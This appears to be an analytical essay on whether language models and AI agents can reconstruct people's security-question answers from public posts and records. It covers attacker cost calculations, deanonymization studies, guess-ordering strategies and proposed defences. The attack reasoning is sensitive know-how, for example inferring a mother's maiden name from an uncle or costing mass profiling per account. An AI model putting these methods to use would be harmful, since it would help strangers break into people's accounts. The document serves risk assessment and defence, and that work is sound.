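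The intruder who broke into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account needed little searching to answer Yahoo's questions. Yahoo first asked for her birthday and zip code, which the intruder said he found through Wikipedia and Google, Brian Prince reported in eWeek. It then asked where she had met her husband, and he learned from another search that they had met at high school.

The man who broke into Palin's account knew the answer to her security question, but he had to enter it the way she had. He tried several versions before "Wasilla high" worked and he could change her password. A stricter limit on guesses might have kept him out. An attacker who infers an answer from someone's posts would also have to match the spelling and abbreviations that person used.

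In *Sarah Palin's E-Mail*, the security writer Schneier repeated a point he first made in 2005, that a security question is a backup password much easier to guess than a good password. A better password would not have protected Palin, because the intruder did not need to know her password.

Twitter executives were less famous but still had enough information online for someone to guess answers to their security questions. *When the Password Doesn't Work* (2016) recounts how a French intruder obtained confidential company data from their accounts in 2009, partly by guessing these answers. He also had a password-reset email sent to an account he owned.

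### People who know the account holder

Partners and friends may know the answers without searching. In 1991, Haga and Zviran asked romantic partners to answer each other's security questions. Rabkin reports that the partners got 38% right with one guess per question, half the rate people achieved on their own questions. People must therefore have missed about a quarter of their own questions.

In 2009, Schechter and colleagues ran a similar test with the security questions of the four big webmail providers. According to Memex's *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, 130 people took part. Participants answered the questions, and people they knew tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers correctly. Dark Reading's *Study* reports that trusted partners guessed 28% of the answers for Hotmail,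 Microsoft's service.

The researchers also measured how often a stranger could guess an answer by trying the other participants' most popular answers. Five guesses were enough for 13% of the answers. Many participants lived in the same area, which probably raised this figure, because neighbours tend to support the same sports team and know the same towns.

Acquaintances guessed 17% of answers and strangers guessed 13%. The gap is surprisingly small, though the rates are hard to compare because strangers had five tries. Acquaintances may have guessed some answers correctly just by giving the answer most people from the same place would give.

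After the Palin case, Prince suggested that Yahoo let users write their own questions. Schechter and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem. Dark Reading reports that a stranger could guess the answers to 15% of user-written questions within five attempts. Users seem to choose subjects as predictable as those the providers chose. Yahoo replaced all nine of its standard questions in February 2009, according to the technology magazine CIO.

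### Dynamic questions at the US tax agency

Dynamic questions avoid some of these weaknesses. For example, "How large was your last car loan?" has no common answer, and few people post the amount. Dynamic questions still failed badly in 2015 at Get Transcript, an online service where Americans could obtain records of their past tax returns.

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, asked visitors for details such as their Social Security number, date of birth and address, then asked questions generated from financial records. In May 2015 the agency announced that thieves had tried to get into about 200,000 taxpayers' accounts and succeeded with about 100,000. By February 2016 it had raised its estimate of the accounts they might have entered to more than 700,000.

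Half of the attempts reported in the first announcement succeeded, which rules out random guessing. The thieves already had personal data from another source, and it was apparently enough for them to answer the questions too.

Rabkin had identified the weakness seven years earlier. Questions drawn from records work only if the service can get information from those records much more easily than an attacker can. He thought this was hard to verify and might become less true as attackers improved. A correct answer doesn't prove that the person giving it is the customer, because a thief could have bought the information.

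Language models that read public posts add little to this kind of attack, since people rarely post the size of a loan. They may still help attackers answer the easier dynamic questions, such as those about past addresses.

### Easy to remember, easy to find

A service could avoid most of these attacks by asking about obscure facts, but then many of its own customers cannot answer. Forty percent of Google's English-speaking US users could not give their answer when they needed it. Bonneau and colleagues report that only 44% of users in France who answered in French succeeded. Codes sent by text message worked for more than 80% of users, and codes sent by email for nearly 75%.

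These rates come from about 11 million attempts to recover accounts in 2013. Impostors may have made some of those attempts, and their failures would make users' memories look worse than they were.

| Question | Chance of guessing the answer | Users who recalled their answer |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% in ten guesses | More than 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% in ten guesses | 74% |
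| Favourite food | 19.7% in one guess | 74% after a month, 47% after a year |
| Frequent flyer number | 4.2% in one guess | 9% |

Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports a fall in recall for favourite food answers. Changing tastes probably contribute to this. A person who registered "pizza" may prefer ramen a year later, and may not remember which one they typed.

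ElcomSoft's *Secret Questions Are Vulnerable To Guessing Attacks, Study Says* reports that questions about frequent flyer and library card numbers were the hardest to guess but also the most likely to be forgotten. The recall rate was 22% for library card numbers and slightly lower for frequent flyer numbers. Schechter and colleagues found the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with participants forgetting 20% of their answers within six months.

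Users remember their city of birth well and strangers rarely guess it, but other people can find it out. The facts people remember about themselves are also the ones they mention to others and that appear in records. Rabkin estimated that an attacker who knew a person's name could discover the answers to slightly over 70% of the memorable questions in his collection, but only 25% of the others.

Ten blind guesses at a user's city of birth succeed 6.9% of the time, so a model that often names the right city would help an attacker a great deal. It would help less against Korean speakers, whose cities of birth attackers could already guess 39% of the time.

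Asking two questions together seems an obvious remedy, and The Register (2010) reported that Bonneau himself recommended multiple questions. Bursztein and Caron later worked out what it would cost if a service asked for both the city of birth and the father's middle name. An attacker's chance of guessing both would fall to 1%, but only 59% of users would remember both. The figures are roughly what one gets by multiplying the rates for the single questions:

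0.069 × 0.146 ≈ 0.01

0.79 × 0.74 ≈ 0.58

Multiplying assumes that the two answers are unrelated. But someone who remembers one fact is probably more likely to remember the other, so more than 59% of users might pass. An attacker with good information about a person's family might also find both answers in the same place, and the second question would then add much less protection.

An invented answer can be unusual and impossible to look up, but people forget invented answers more easily than true ones. After the Palin case, iTnews' *Palin e-mail hack raises new concerns* quoted advice to give false answers and keep a written copy with one's birth certificate and passport. This works, but it turns the answer into a second password kept on paper, and security questions were meant to have answers that nobody needed to write down.

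The Google and dating-site studies date from 2015, so they can't show how people answer in the 2020s. Favourite foods and fashionable pet names may have changed since then, but people who were adults at the time still have the same birthplace and mother's maiden name. An answer registered in 2013 may also still be on file.

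## Which security answers can be reconstructed from public text?

A model can often infer someone's city of birth or approximate age from posts that state neither. It can't infer a dog's name this way, but it may find the name if someone has posted it. The size of an old car loan usually doesn't appear in any public text, so a model usually can't reconstruct it from posts.

The table applies this distinction to ten common questions. Only city of birth and age have a measured accuracy for inference from posts.

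| Question | How public text can give the answer | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | Inference from cues | GPT-4 matched 38 of 41 readers' labels, though a country was sometimes enough |
| Date of birth | Inference for the year, a dated clue for the day | 78.3% for age, within five years |
| Favourite team | Inference from hometown and interests | None for teams, 76.2% for broad interests |
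| Favourite food | Inference, or a post that names it | None |
| First school | A short list from the hometown, or text that names it | None |
| Where someone met their spouse | A guess from shared history, or text that tells the story | None |
| Childhood street | Text or a record that names it | None, though the agent built by Paleka and colleagues sometimes found home addresses |
| Pet's name | Text that names it | None, only single cases |
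| Mother's maiden name | A record, or a relative's surname | Texas records left one candidate for about 2.4 million people |
| Size of a past loan | Usually nothing | None |

### Facts a model can infer from cues

Dialect and school memories show where someone grew up, which is often but not always where they were born. A child from a small town may have been born in the nearest city with a maternity ward, but an attacker with three guesses can try both the town and the city. These cues help much less with someone who moved away at age two, because they will have the accent and memories of another place.

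A date of birth is much harder to guess than an age. If a model knows only that a writer was born within five years of 1985, about 4,000 dates remain, and three guesses succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Knowing the exact year leaves 365 dates and raises the chance to only 0.8%. But a post from 14 March 2019 that reads "thirty today" gives the full date, 14 March 1989. The chance of success depends mostly on whether such a post exists, which a model's average accuracy at guessing age doesn't measure.

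People tend to support a team from their hometown. If a city has two big football clubs, an attacker who has inferred the city can try both. The published figure for interests doesn't measure how well models infer a favourite team, since a model could be marked correct for answering "sports" without naming a club.

It is less certain that a model can reconstruct someone's favorite food, because their current tastes may not match the answer they registered. A model would also be worth using only if it did better than guessing "pizza" for everyone, and no study has tested whether it can.

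### Names that someone has written down

For The Straits Times' *AI chatbots know more about you than you realise* (2026), journalists invented a man called Marcus and wrote questions he might ask a chatbot. From the questions alone, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly identified many of his attributes, including his sex, age, location, job, nationality and hobbies, none of which is a name.

A model can find a pet's name only if someone has written it publicly, whether the owner or, for example, a partner captioning a photo. But many services ask about a first pet, which may have died before anyone in the family had a social media account. A model that finds the current dog's name would then give the wrong answer, despite good evidence that the name belongs to the owner's pet.

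A model can narrow down the name of a person's school by inferring their town, because each town has a limited number of schools. If a village has only one primary school, identifying the village is enough to identify the school. In a city with 100 schools of equal size, three guesses have a 3% chance of including the right one, so the model needs another clue, such as the neighbourhood.

Similarly, if both partners attended the same university in the same years, the university is a reasonable guess for where they met, but they may have met at work ten years later. The agent reconstructed when two relationships overlapped, so it could find dates, but this doesn't show how often it could find out where a couple met.

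A person's home address answers the question about their childhood street only if they never moved. Their parents' address may be more useful, since some parents still live in the house where they raised their children.

A model that correctly identifies someone's maternal uncle can infer their mother's maiden name, even if no text links that name to her, because her brother probably has the surname she was born with. Mistaking an uncle by marriage for her brother would lead the model to the wrong surname. Antipov reports that the agent discovered one volunteer's unpublicised family tie to a senior military officer, so it can sometimes connect relatives. In Spain and much of Latin America, the question is even easier to answer, because people's second surname is usually their mother's first surname.

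### Facts that leave no public trace

Details of few loans can be found in public text, although county land records in the United States usually include mortgages. A model might infer a broad income range from someone's posts, but that is far too vague to work as a typed answer to a security question about a loan.

Vague information can help an attacker more when the service offers a list of options. In an invented example, each question has five options, and the attacker's rough idea of the person's income rules out two of them. The chance of guessing one answer rises from 20% to 33%, and the chance of guessing four in a row rises from 0.16% to 1.2%. The attacker could rule out fewer options if they were close together.

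### When a service asks two questions

Suppose a service asks for a city of birth and a pet's name, and allows three guesses at each. In the table below, the percentages for each question are invented, and the last column is their product.

| What the attacker has read | City of birth | Pet's name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Posts that never mention the pet | 85% | 5% | About 4% |
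| Posts that name the pet | 85% | 90% | About 77% |

If the posts don't mention the pet, the attacker still has to rely on popular names, which work for 5% of the population. The chance of getting both answers is

0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425

This is more than eight times the rate without the posts, but an attacker who wants one particular account will still probably fail, because the attack fails on about 96% of accounts. Someone who tries 10,000 accounts would get past both questions on 425 of them, compared with 50 without the posts.

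The two successes may not be independent, since popular pet names differ between countries and a person's posts can reveal their country. But the chance of getting both answers cannot exceed the chance of getting the harder one, so it is at most 5% here. If the posts name the pet, the chance of getting both is between 75% and 85%, however the two successes are related.

The service's rules matter too. If it accepted a correct answer to either question, the posts that never mention the pet would be enough for 86% of accounts:

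1 − (0.15 × 0.95) ≈ 0.86

A stricter service would check the two answers together and never reveal which one was wrong. With three attempts in total, the attacker would do best to keep the most likely city and change only the pet's name. If that city had a 70% chance of being right, the overall success rate would be 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%.

The pet question protects a user only if nobody has mentioned the pet's name in public. The service can't easily tell which users this applies to, because it doesn't know what their relatives have posted.

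### A true answer the service rejects

In the example, 85% is the chance of finding the true city, which may not match the text on record.

Spelling is the simplest problem for an attacker. A user born in St. Louis may have typed "St Louis" or "Saint Louis", and the attacker may have to use a guess on each. A service can ignore capitals and full stops, which helps customers who have forgotten how they typed the answer but also helps attackers.

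People also name places imprecisely. Someone born in Salford, next to Manchester, may have registered "Manchester" because more people know it. A model that correctly inferred Salford would then fail the question, while a less precise model that answered Manchester would pass. The person's posts might show which name they normally use, and a model could guess that one first.

False answers are harder to overcome. Suppose 75% of users registered their true city and the attacker tries the right spelling for 90% of those. If the model does equally well on both kinds of user, the rate falls from 85% to 57%:

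0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.57

If the second question asks for the unmentioned pet's name, the combined rate falls from about 4% to about 3%. The 5% for the pet's name needs no correction if it comes from a count of registered answers, which already includes misspellings and lies. Google's 2015 figures come from such counts, unlike accuracy figures for language models.

People often make up the same false answers, so an attacker might do better to use the last guess on a popular answer than on the model's third choice.

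爱范儿 describes a test in which Paleka and colleagues planted false public details about one volunteer. They changed the volunteer's birth year and hometown on a social platform, altered internship dates on LinkedIn, and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent checked these details against other sources and noted in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was that the agent spent 5% more of its budget.

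This shows, for one person, that false public information may not hide the truth. It doesn't test false answers registered with a service, which nobody outside the service can see. If the volunteer had registered the same false hometown with a bank, an attacker relying on the agent's correct inference would have submitted the true town and failed. A careful attacker could still have tried the false town next, since the agent had also found it.

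### What researchers have argued about the threat

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let criminals scale up targeted attacks. They express the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and building the attack

An attacker can raise profits by using a model to tailor the attack to each victim, and the model's errors matter little. If 10% of the attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses about 10% of the income.

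In a short section on passwords and security questions, the paper describes an attacker who wants to guess someone's password or security answer and may have collected information about that person. The attacker may also have stolen hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that nobody can read them directly, and can then test unlimited guesses against them on their own computer. A website might allow only three tries, so the order of the guesses matters much more there.

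Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could help an attacker guess passwords in two ways. It could gather information about the victim, for example from social media, and it could learn which passwords are most likely for someone with those characteristics. The first is already possible in principle, since *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* showed that models with web access could retrieve and analyse social media accounts. Carlini and colleagues mention security questions when describing the threat, but don't work out how a model would answer one.

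They did not test this attack. It is one of several ideas for which they could not easily find a realistic and ethical experiment, and they recommend testing these ideas in future work.

Their measurements concern other attacks. In one, models searched the Enron emails, about half a million messages from 150 employees of the failed energy company. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanning program found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. The passwords were written in the emails, so the model had to recognise them rather than guess them.

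In another test, the researchers had models examine 540 photos from one team member's phone. The models identified family members and recovered their dates of birth, addresses and professions from scanned documents. These details could answer several security questions, but an attacker would first need access to the phone or its photos.

Carlini and colleagues also tested a model on public documents, including 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy that the US government released in 2025. The model picked out 767 possible Social Security numbers, of which 708 were right. A conventional program working from machine-read text found only 142. The model could also read a handwritten number in a poor scan. In the same way, a model may make a name in an old scanned document easy to find, even if nobody ever typed it.

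Searching at random is expensive, however. The researchers had a model examine a million images from the web and confirmed sensitive financial information in only 12. At their estimate of one cent per image, the search would cost about $10,000, or more than $800 per find. An attacker would need some idea of where to look, and even then might not find loan details.

### Why guessing a password is a different task

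Language models did very badly in a direct test of password guessing. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 20,000 fictional people, each with a name, username, date of birth, location, hobbies, favourite word, email address and password. The test gave three openly available models everything except the password and asked for ten guesses at it.

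The scores are k-guess success rates, like those for security questions. The table includes the weakest and best of the five conventional methods in the paper's results.

| Method | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.00% | 0.51% | 1.34% |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 0.00% | 0.53% | 0.64% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| Keyboard patterns (weakest conventional method) | 6.5% | 12.2% | 17.0% |
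| Probabilistic grammar (best conventional method) | 13.2% | 22.5% | 31.1% |

A keyboard-pattern method tries runs of neighbouring keys, such as "qwerty". A probabilistic grammar learns common password structures, such as a word followed by digits, and tries the most likely combinations first.

These scores ignored capitals and punctuation. When the password had to match exactly, none of the three models got any right, and TinyLlama's score fell from 1.34% (268 people) to zero.

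The result is weak evidence about capable models. Rehman and colleagues tested three small models, each with roughly a billion parameters or fewer and no extra training on leaked passwords. They did not test GPT-4 or anything comparable.

The test itself also has problems. Rehman and colleagues describe how they generated the personal details but not how the fictional people got their passwords. If a program built the passwords from simple patterns, conventional methods that try such patterns would have had an advantage. A 17% success rate for keyboard patterns would be surprisingly high for real passwords. The paper also gives two different ten-guess scores for its rule-based method, 21.9% in the results table and 33.07% in the discussion.

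Even a flawless version of this experiment would be weak evidence about truthful security answers. The models already had the person's date of birth and location and had to predict the password that person would make from them. Someone born in Leeds in 1985 might choose "Leeds1985", "L33ds!85" or something unrelated to either fact. If a security question asks for the city of birth, an attacker who knows it is Leeds already has the answer, apart from the matching problems above.

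Biographical facts also leave traces that good passwords don't. A person's birthplace was fixed long before they opened the account, and it may have influenced how they speak and what they remember. Their relatives know it too. Websites advise people to choose passwords that have no such connection to their lives.

A false security answer is more like a password, since the user invented it for the form. The model would again have to predict a choice, though facts about the user might suggest what they would invent. Rehman and colleagues cite earlier work by Kanta and colleagues that used people's interests and social media content to improve lists of password guesses. It is unknown how much such information would help a current model guess an invented mother's maiden name.

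### No test against registered answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models can reconstruct security answers that real people had registered. Such an experiment would need both the answers and public text by or about the same people, and the studies so far have had only one or the other.

The Google study had people's registered security answers, but it predates current language models. Staab and colleagues had Reddit comments without the commenters' registered answers. The dating-site leak contained real answers, but giving those people's profiles to a model without their consent would be hard to justify. Companies may have run private tests on their own users, but no results seem to be public.

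The closest available measure is the agent's 78% score on the questions that Paleka and colleagues asked about seven volunteers. However, that score measures how often the agent found true facts about the volunteers, not the answers they had registered for security questions. It also combines different kinds of questions, so it doesn't show how well the agent would do on questions about a first pet or a childhood street.

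The real success rate could be lower than the measured accuracy, because people lie in their security answers, misspell them or name a neighbouring city. But newer agents can search records and relatives' pages as well as the person's own posts, so the rate could also be higher than in the older inference experiments. Nobody has measured how far these effects offset each other.

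## Could this be done to millions of people?

An attacker who wants to open very many accounts cares less about the price of one investigation than about the price of one success. Some investigations fail, and the attacker has to pay for those too:

cost per success = cost per person / chance that all required answers are right

### What two correct answers cost

The best available numbers for this formula come from Paleka and colleagues' comparison of an AI agent with private investigators. Their 88 questions were about volunteers' lives in general and were not security questions. If a service asked two questions as hard as these, and getting one right didn't change the chance of getting the other right, the agent would get both right for 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30% of people, at $16 per person.

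| Who answers | Cost per person | One answer right | Both answers right | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | 30% | $53 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | 61% | $115 |
| Investigator | $284 | 55% | 30% | $939 |

The larger budget doubles the success rate but costs more than four times as much per person. An attacker who will take any account therefore gets more accounts for the same money with the small budget, while someone after one particular person has a reason to pay for the larger one. If the service asked five questions, the larger budget would be cheaper for both attackers, at about $242 per success compared with $318.

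The two answers probably aren't independent, because someone with a lot of public information is easier to investigate on every question. If the agent always got both answers right or both wrong, each success would cost $29. If its mistakes overlapped as little as possible, it would get both right for 10% of people, and each success would cost $160.

Investigating a million people at $16 each would cost $16 million and produce about 300,000 pairs of correct answers. Human investigators would charge $284 million for about the same result and work four million hours, a year's work for roughly 2,000 people. Few criminals have $16 million to spend, but a criminal could start with 100 people for $1,600 and continue only if that made money. According to 爱范儿, the researchers worry that better models and falling prices will extend such investigations to thousands of ordinary people.

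*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) puts the cost of a cheaper kind of profiling at less than $3 per person, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These profiles don't answer a fixed list of questions, so the cost per success is unknown. But a $3 profile would match the $53 in the table if it answered only 24% of the questions correctly.

The same study shows why the cost can't easily fall to almost nothing. Without web search, the model DeepSeek V3 produced an average of only 2.9 web addresses and facts. Models have therefore memorised little about the people in the study, so an attacker has to pay for a new search for each person.

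### Matching posts to names

All these costs are for an attacker who knows whom to investigate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested account linking both from posts to a name and from a name to posts.

To test whether a model could identify people from their posts, researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, then gave the summaries to an agent with web search. The agent named the right person for 226 users (67% recall) and the wrong person for 25 (90% precision). It named nobody for almost all the others.

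Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. Suppose an attacker used the agent to identify these users, then spent $16 investigating each of the 251 people it named. If the investigations produced both security answers for 30% of the correctly named people, the attacker would get about 68 pairs of answers for $64 to $79 each, compared with $53 when the name is already known. This calculation combines results from two unrelated groups of people, but it suggests that having to identify users first doesn't make the attack much more expensive when identification succeeds this often.

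The method would usually work less well than it did on the Hacker News users. Those users had publicly said who they were, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision was between 72% and 90%.

One test used people whose names the researchers did not know. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct after comparing the interviews with the scientists' academic profiles. CyberScoop reports the result as 9 of 125, which includes the 92 scientists the agent did not try to identify. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because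 they publish their work under their own names.

To work in the opposite direction, from a name to pseudonymous posts, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarised what people had revealed about themselves, a similarity search produced a shortlist for each profile, and other models selected a match or none. The researchers could then accept only matches above a chosen confidence level. When they set that level so that 90% of accepted matches were correct, the method found about 55% of the true matches. At 99%, it found 45%. An older method, adapted from one that had identified Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

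Finding the right person gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, because more people resemble them. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with all 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend and estimated a recall of about 45% for a million candidates. In a separate test, they split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the parts. They estimated a recall of about 35% for a million candidates in that test, but the largest pool they tried had 10,000, and they call the estimate a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

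These recall figures also apply only where there is a match to find. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and a method that names somebody for them is always wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, TPR is the share the method matches to the right account, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong one. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom the method still returns an account.

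Suppose the method names the right account for 55% of the people who have a match, the wrong account for 6% of them, and an account for 5% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 90% of the accounts it names are correct. If only one person in ten has a match, that drops to 52%.

An attacker can restore precision by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. On the split Reddit histories, recall at 90% precision stayed at 9% or more even when only one person in 10,000 had a match. Among a million people, that means 100 would have a match and the method would find about nine of them. Lermen and colleagues take this recall as a sign that the method still works when matches are very rare. Being found matters a great deal to those nine people, but so few matches would hardly support an attack on millions of accounts.

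The amount people write also matters. In one test, the researchers tried to match people's writing about films across different Reddit forums. At 90% precision, they correctly matched 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Three of the researchers, Lermen, Paleka and Tramèr, also worked on the comparison with private investigators. Much of the evidence about large-scale attacks therefore comes from one small group, which has not released its matching code either.

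### People who have written too little

These experiments started with volunteers or with people who already posted on Reddit, Hacker News or similar sites. None drew a random sample of the public, so they can't show what share of people have enough text online for a model to infer their private attributes. Many people only read such sites or write only in private groups.

When a model can read profiles cheaply, failing on most users means fewer victims but adds little to the cost of each one. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 read 520 profiles for about $20 and correctly inferred 38 birthplaces that human readers had been able to label. That is about 53 cents per birthplace, even though more than 90% of the profiles yielded nothing usable. At the same rate, reading a million users' posts would cost about $40,000 and yield about 73,000 birthplaces. Typical users would probably yield fewer,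 since this sample favoured revealing profiles.

Unless the attacker could tell which birthplaces were right, the 73,000 correct ones would be mixed with far more wrong guesses, and the attacker would have to try them all on the service.

Using an agent to investigate a person costs more than having a model read a page of their posts, but it depends less on what the person has written because the agent can also use public registers and relatives' posts.

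### Guess limits and further checks

A limit on guesses protects less well against an attacker who has good information, because their first guess is more likely to be right and they have less need of the others. In the invented birthplace example from the beginning, reducing the limit from three guesses to one would cut the success rate of an attacker who knows nothing from 33% to 20%, a fall of two fifths. The rate for an attacker who had read the user's posts would fall by only a quarter, from 80% to 60%.

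Locking an account after a few mistakes protects only that account, but a service can also watch for unusual numbers of attempts across all its accounts. An attacker who makes many wrong guesses should therefore be easier to notice. Services don't always notice in time. The US tax agency announced the 2015 attack only after thieves had got into many taxpayers' accounts.

A second check can stop an attacker who has the correct answers. If the service also sends a code to the account holder's phone, the attacker needs access to that phone too. Google combined security answers with other signals, and GOV.UK One Login also asks for details from a document. It is unclear how many services in 2026 still let someone in with the answers alone.

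The attacker also needs to know which account belongs to the person. A name and a birthplace don't reveal the email address someone uses at a bank, although many people's email addresses contain their names.

An attacker who gets into an account still has to make money from it. At a cost of $53 per success, the average account would have to bring in more than $53 for the attacker to profit. If only one account in ten contained anything worth stealing, that one would have to bring in more than $530. Somebody also has to look through each mailbox, work out what is valuable and move the money without getting caught. Models can do some of the reading, as when one found passwords in the Enron emails, but the attacker would still have to get past the bank's checks on transfers.

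The following example puts these obstacles together for a million accounts at a service that asks two questions. All the percentages are invented.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has enough public information | 20% | 200,000 |
| The attacker identifies the right person | 70% | 140,000 |
| Both answers are right within the guess limit | 30% | 42,000 |
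| The service asks for nothing else | 25% | 10,500 |
| The account brings in money | 10% | 1,050 |

If the attacker knows in advance which 200,000 people have enough public information and spends $16 on each, the total is $3.2 million. That is about $305 for each account opened and $3,048 for each account that brings in money, compared with the $53 from the simple formula.

The cost depends heavily on what the attacker can find out before paying. If the service's recovery page showed which accounts needed a phone code, the attacker could skip those and investigate only 50,000 people. The attacker would still open 10,500 accounts, but each would cost about $76. Obstacles reduce the number of victims, but they raise the cost per victim mainly when the attacker can't see them in advance.

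Paleka and colleagues warn about governments as well as criminals, and a government could easily afford $16 million. But it may have simpler ways to get into an account, such as a legal order to the provider, so it would probably find the dossiers more useful than the security answers.

### Stolen data may be cheaper

Criminals may have little need to infer personal facts from public text, because stolen databases already contain many of them. The thieves who attacked the US tax agency apparently relied on such data, years before language models could have helped them.

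Stolen records also cover people who have never posted anything, and they can contain exact dates and loan amounts. Thieves who steal the answers to security questions also get any false answers people gave. Someone who registered "Atlantis" as a birthplace on the hacked dating site may have used it at a bank too, and no model could infer that from the person's posts.

Under the cost model, a stolen record that reliably answered both questions would be cheaper than the $16 investigation at any price below $53. A thief who copies a whole database, or downloads a published one, may pay far less than that per person. Stolen data would lose this advantage if most of the records were out of date or lacked the answers the service required.

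The usual reply is that inference can reveal facts no database holds. A credit bureau has no reason to record where someone met their spouse or which football team they supported as a child, but people mention such things in posts or leave clues to them. Inference can also work on someone whose records have never leaked.

This is true, but it applies to fewer questions than it may seem to. Many companies and public offices also record age, location and birthplace, and nobody has measured how well models infer a favourite team or the place where a couple met. The investigator study doesn't settle this either, because its agent could also search leaked data.

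An attacker can combine leaked data with a model's inferences. A leaked customer list may contain a name, an email address and a date of birth, so the attacker knows whose account to try. A model could then search that person's public posts for a detail the list lacks, such as a pet's name, and use the date of birth to help rule out other people with the same name. Models may therefore add most to the risk for people whose data has already partly leaked.

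### Evidence of real misuse

No public report appears to document a criminal using a language model to answer security questions. The closest case is Volta-Autodoxer, malware that Cisco's security research group, Talos, found on Windows computers. According to Xataka's *Un nuevo malware no solo roba tus contraseñas*, the program steals passwords, payment cards, screenshots and browser cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. It then has AI models write a dossier on the victim, including an address, an employer and an approximate year of birth.

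The models also rank what the victim owns by how profitable it would be to steal, and assess how careful the victim is with passwords. If this is right, criminals already use models to decide which victims are worth their time. Having to make that choice is one of the obstacles to exploiting large numbers of accounts after breaking into them.

But Volta-Autodoxer isn't evidence that criminals infer security answers from public text, because its dossiers come entirely from stolen data. Its users may not even need security answers, since a stolen password or a cookie from an open session can get them into an account without any questions. The Talos researchers only suspect that criminals sell the program to one another as a customisable kit, and their employer, Cisco, sells security products.

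Wider surveys of AI-assisted crime are even less specific. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and a group at ITMO University reviewed 55 documented cases. The attackers used AI for reconnaissance, malicious code, work with stolen data, and extortion. Reconnaissance could include looking up personal facts, but the article mentions no attack on security questions. Models acted entirely or almost entirely on their own in five of the cases, and those five include tests and legal searches for vulnerabilities as well as crimes.

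The same review is a reason to doubt criminals' advertisements. Its researchers examined leaked source code from a service that claimed to sell an unrestricted AI for hacking. The service ran an openly available model from the French company Mistral. The model retold public articles about security, and some advertised features didn't exist. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Kommersant gives prices of $60 to $700 for such services, which shows that some people will pay for criminal AI tools but not that the tools work.

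Attackers may also find a personal profile more useful for phishing than for answering security questions. In an experiment by Harvard researchers that Xataka describes, an AI tool searched for information about each participant and wrote a tailored email. It profiled 88% of them accurately, and 54% clicked the link in the email, compared with 12% for a generic message. A click alone doesn't give the attacker access to an account, but a convincing message can lead someone to type a password or a phone code into a fake page. Limits on guesses don't help there, because the victim enters the correct information, including a made-up birthplace if that is their security answer and the page asks for it.

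The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. When someone gives a service the right birthplace, the service can't tell whether the answer came from memory, a relative, a stolen file or a model. Talos could study Volta-Autodoxer because it had a copy of the program, but an attacker who runs a model on their own computer and types in the answers leaves no program on the victim's computer for anyone to find.

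## Can writers, platforms, developers or the law prevent the inference?

A service can't tell where a correct answer came from, so a defence against inference has to work before the attacker has the answer. Writers can change what they post, platforms can limit who collects it, developers can train models to refuse, and lawmakers can restrict profiling. The best-tested of these defences is having a model rewrite the text. This greatly lowers the accuracy of inference, but in one test an attacker with three guesses would still have been right more than half the time.

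### What writers notice

People are bad at judging what a text reveals. For *Beyond PII*, Synthia Wang and Nick Feamster asked 240 people in the United States which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts. They did only slightly better than chance. The participants then learned what the model could infer, said how much this concerned them, and tried to rewrite the text to hide the attribute without changing the meaning.

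Participants' rewrites worked in 28% of cases, which was better than Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from text, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better.

For example, changing the comment "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn" to "the wait for a hook turn is endless" leaves the clue in place. Changing it to "I always get stuck at that junction" removes the clue, but also removes the detail that made the complaint interesting.

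The participants also had an advantage over ordinary writers because they knew which attribute to hide. Someone who doesn't suspect that a post reveals their home city has no reason to change it.

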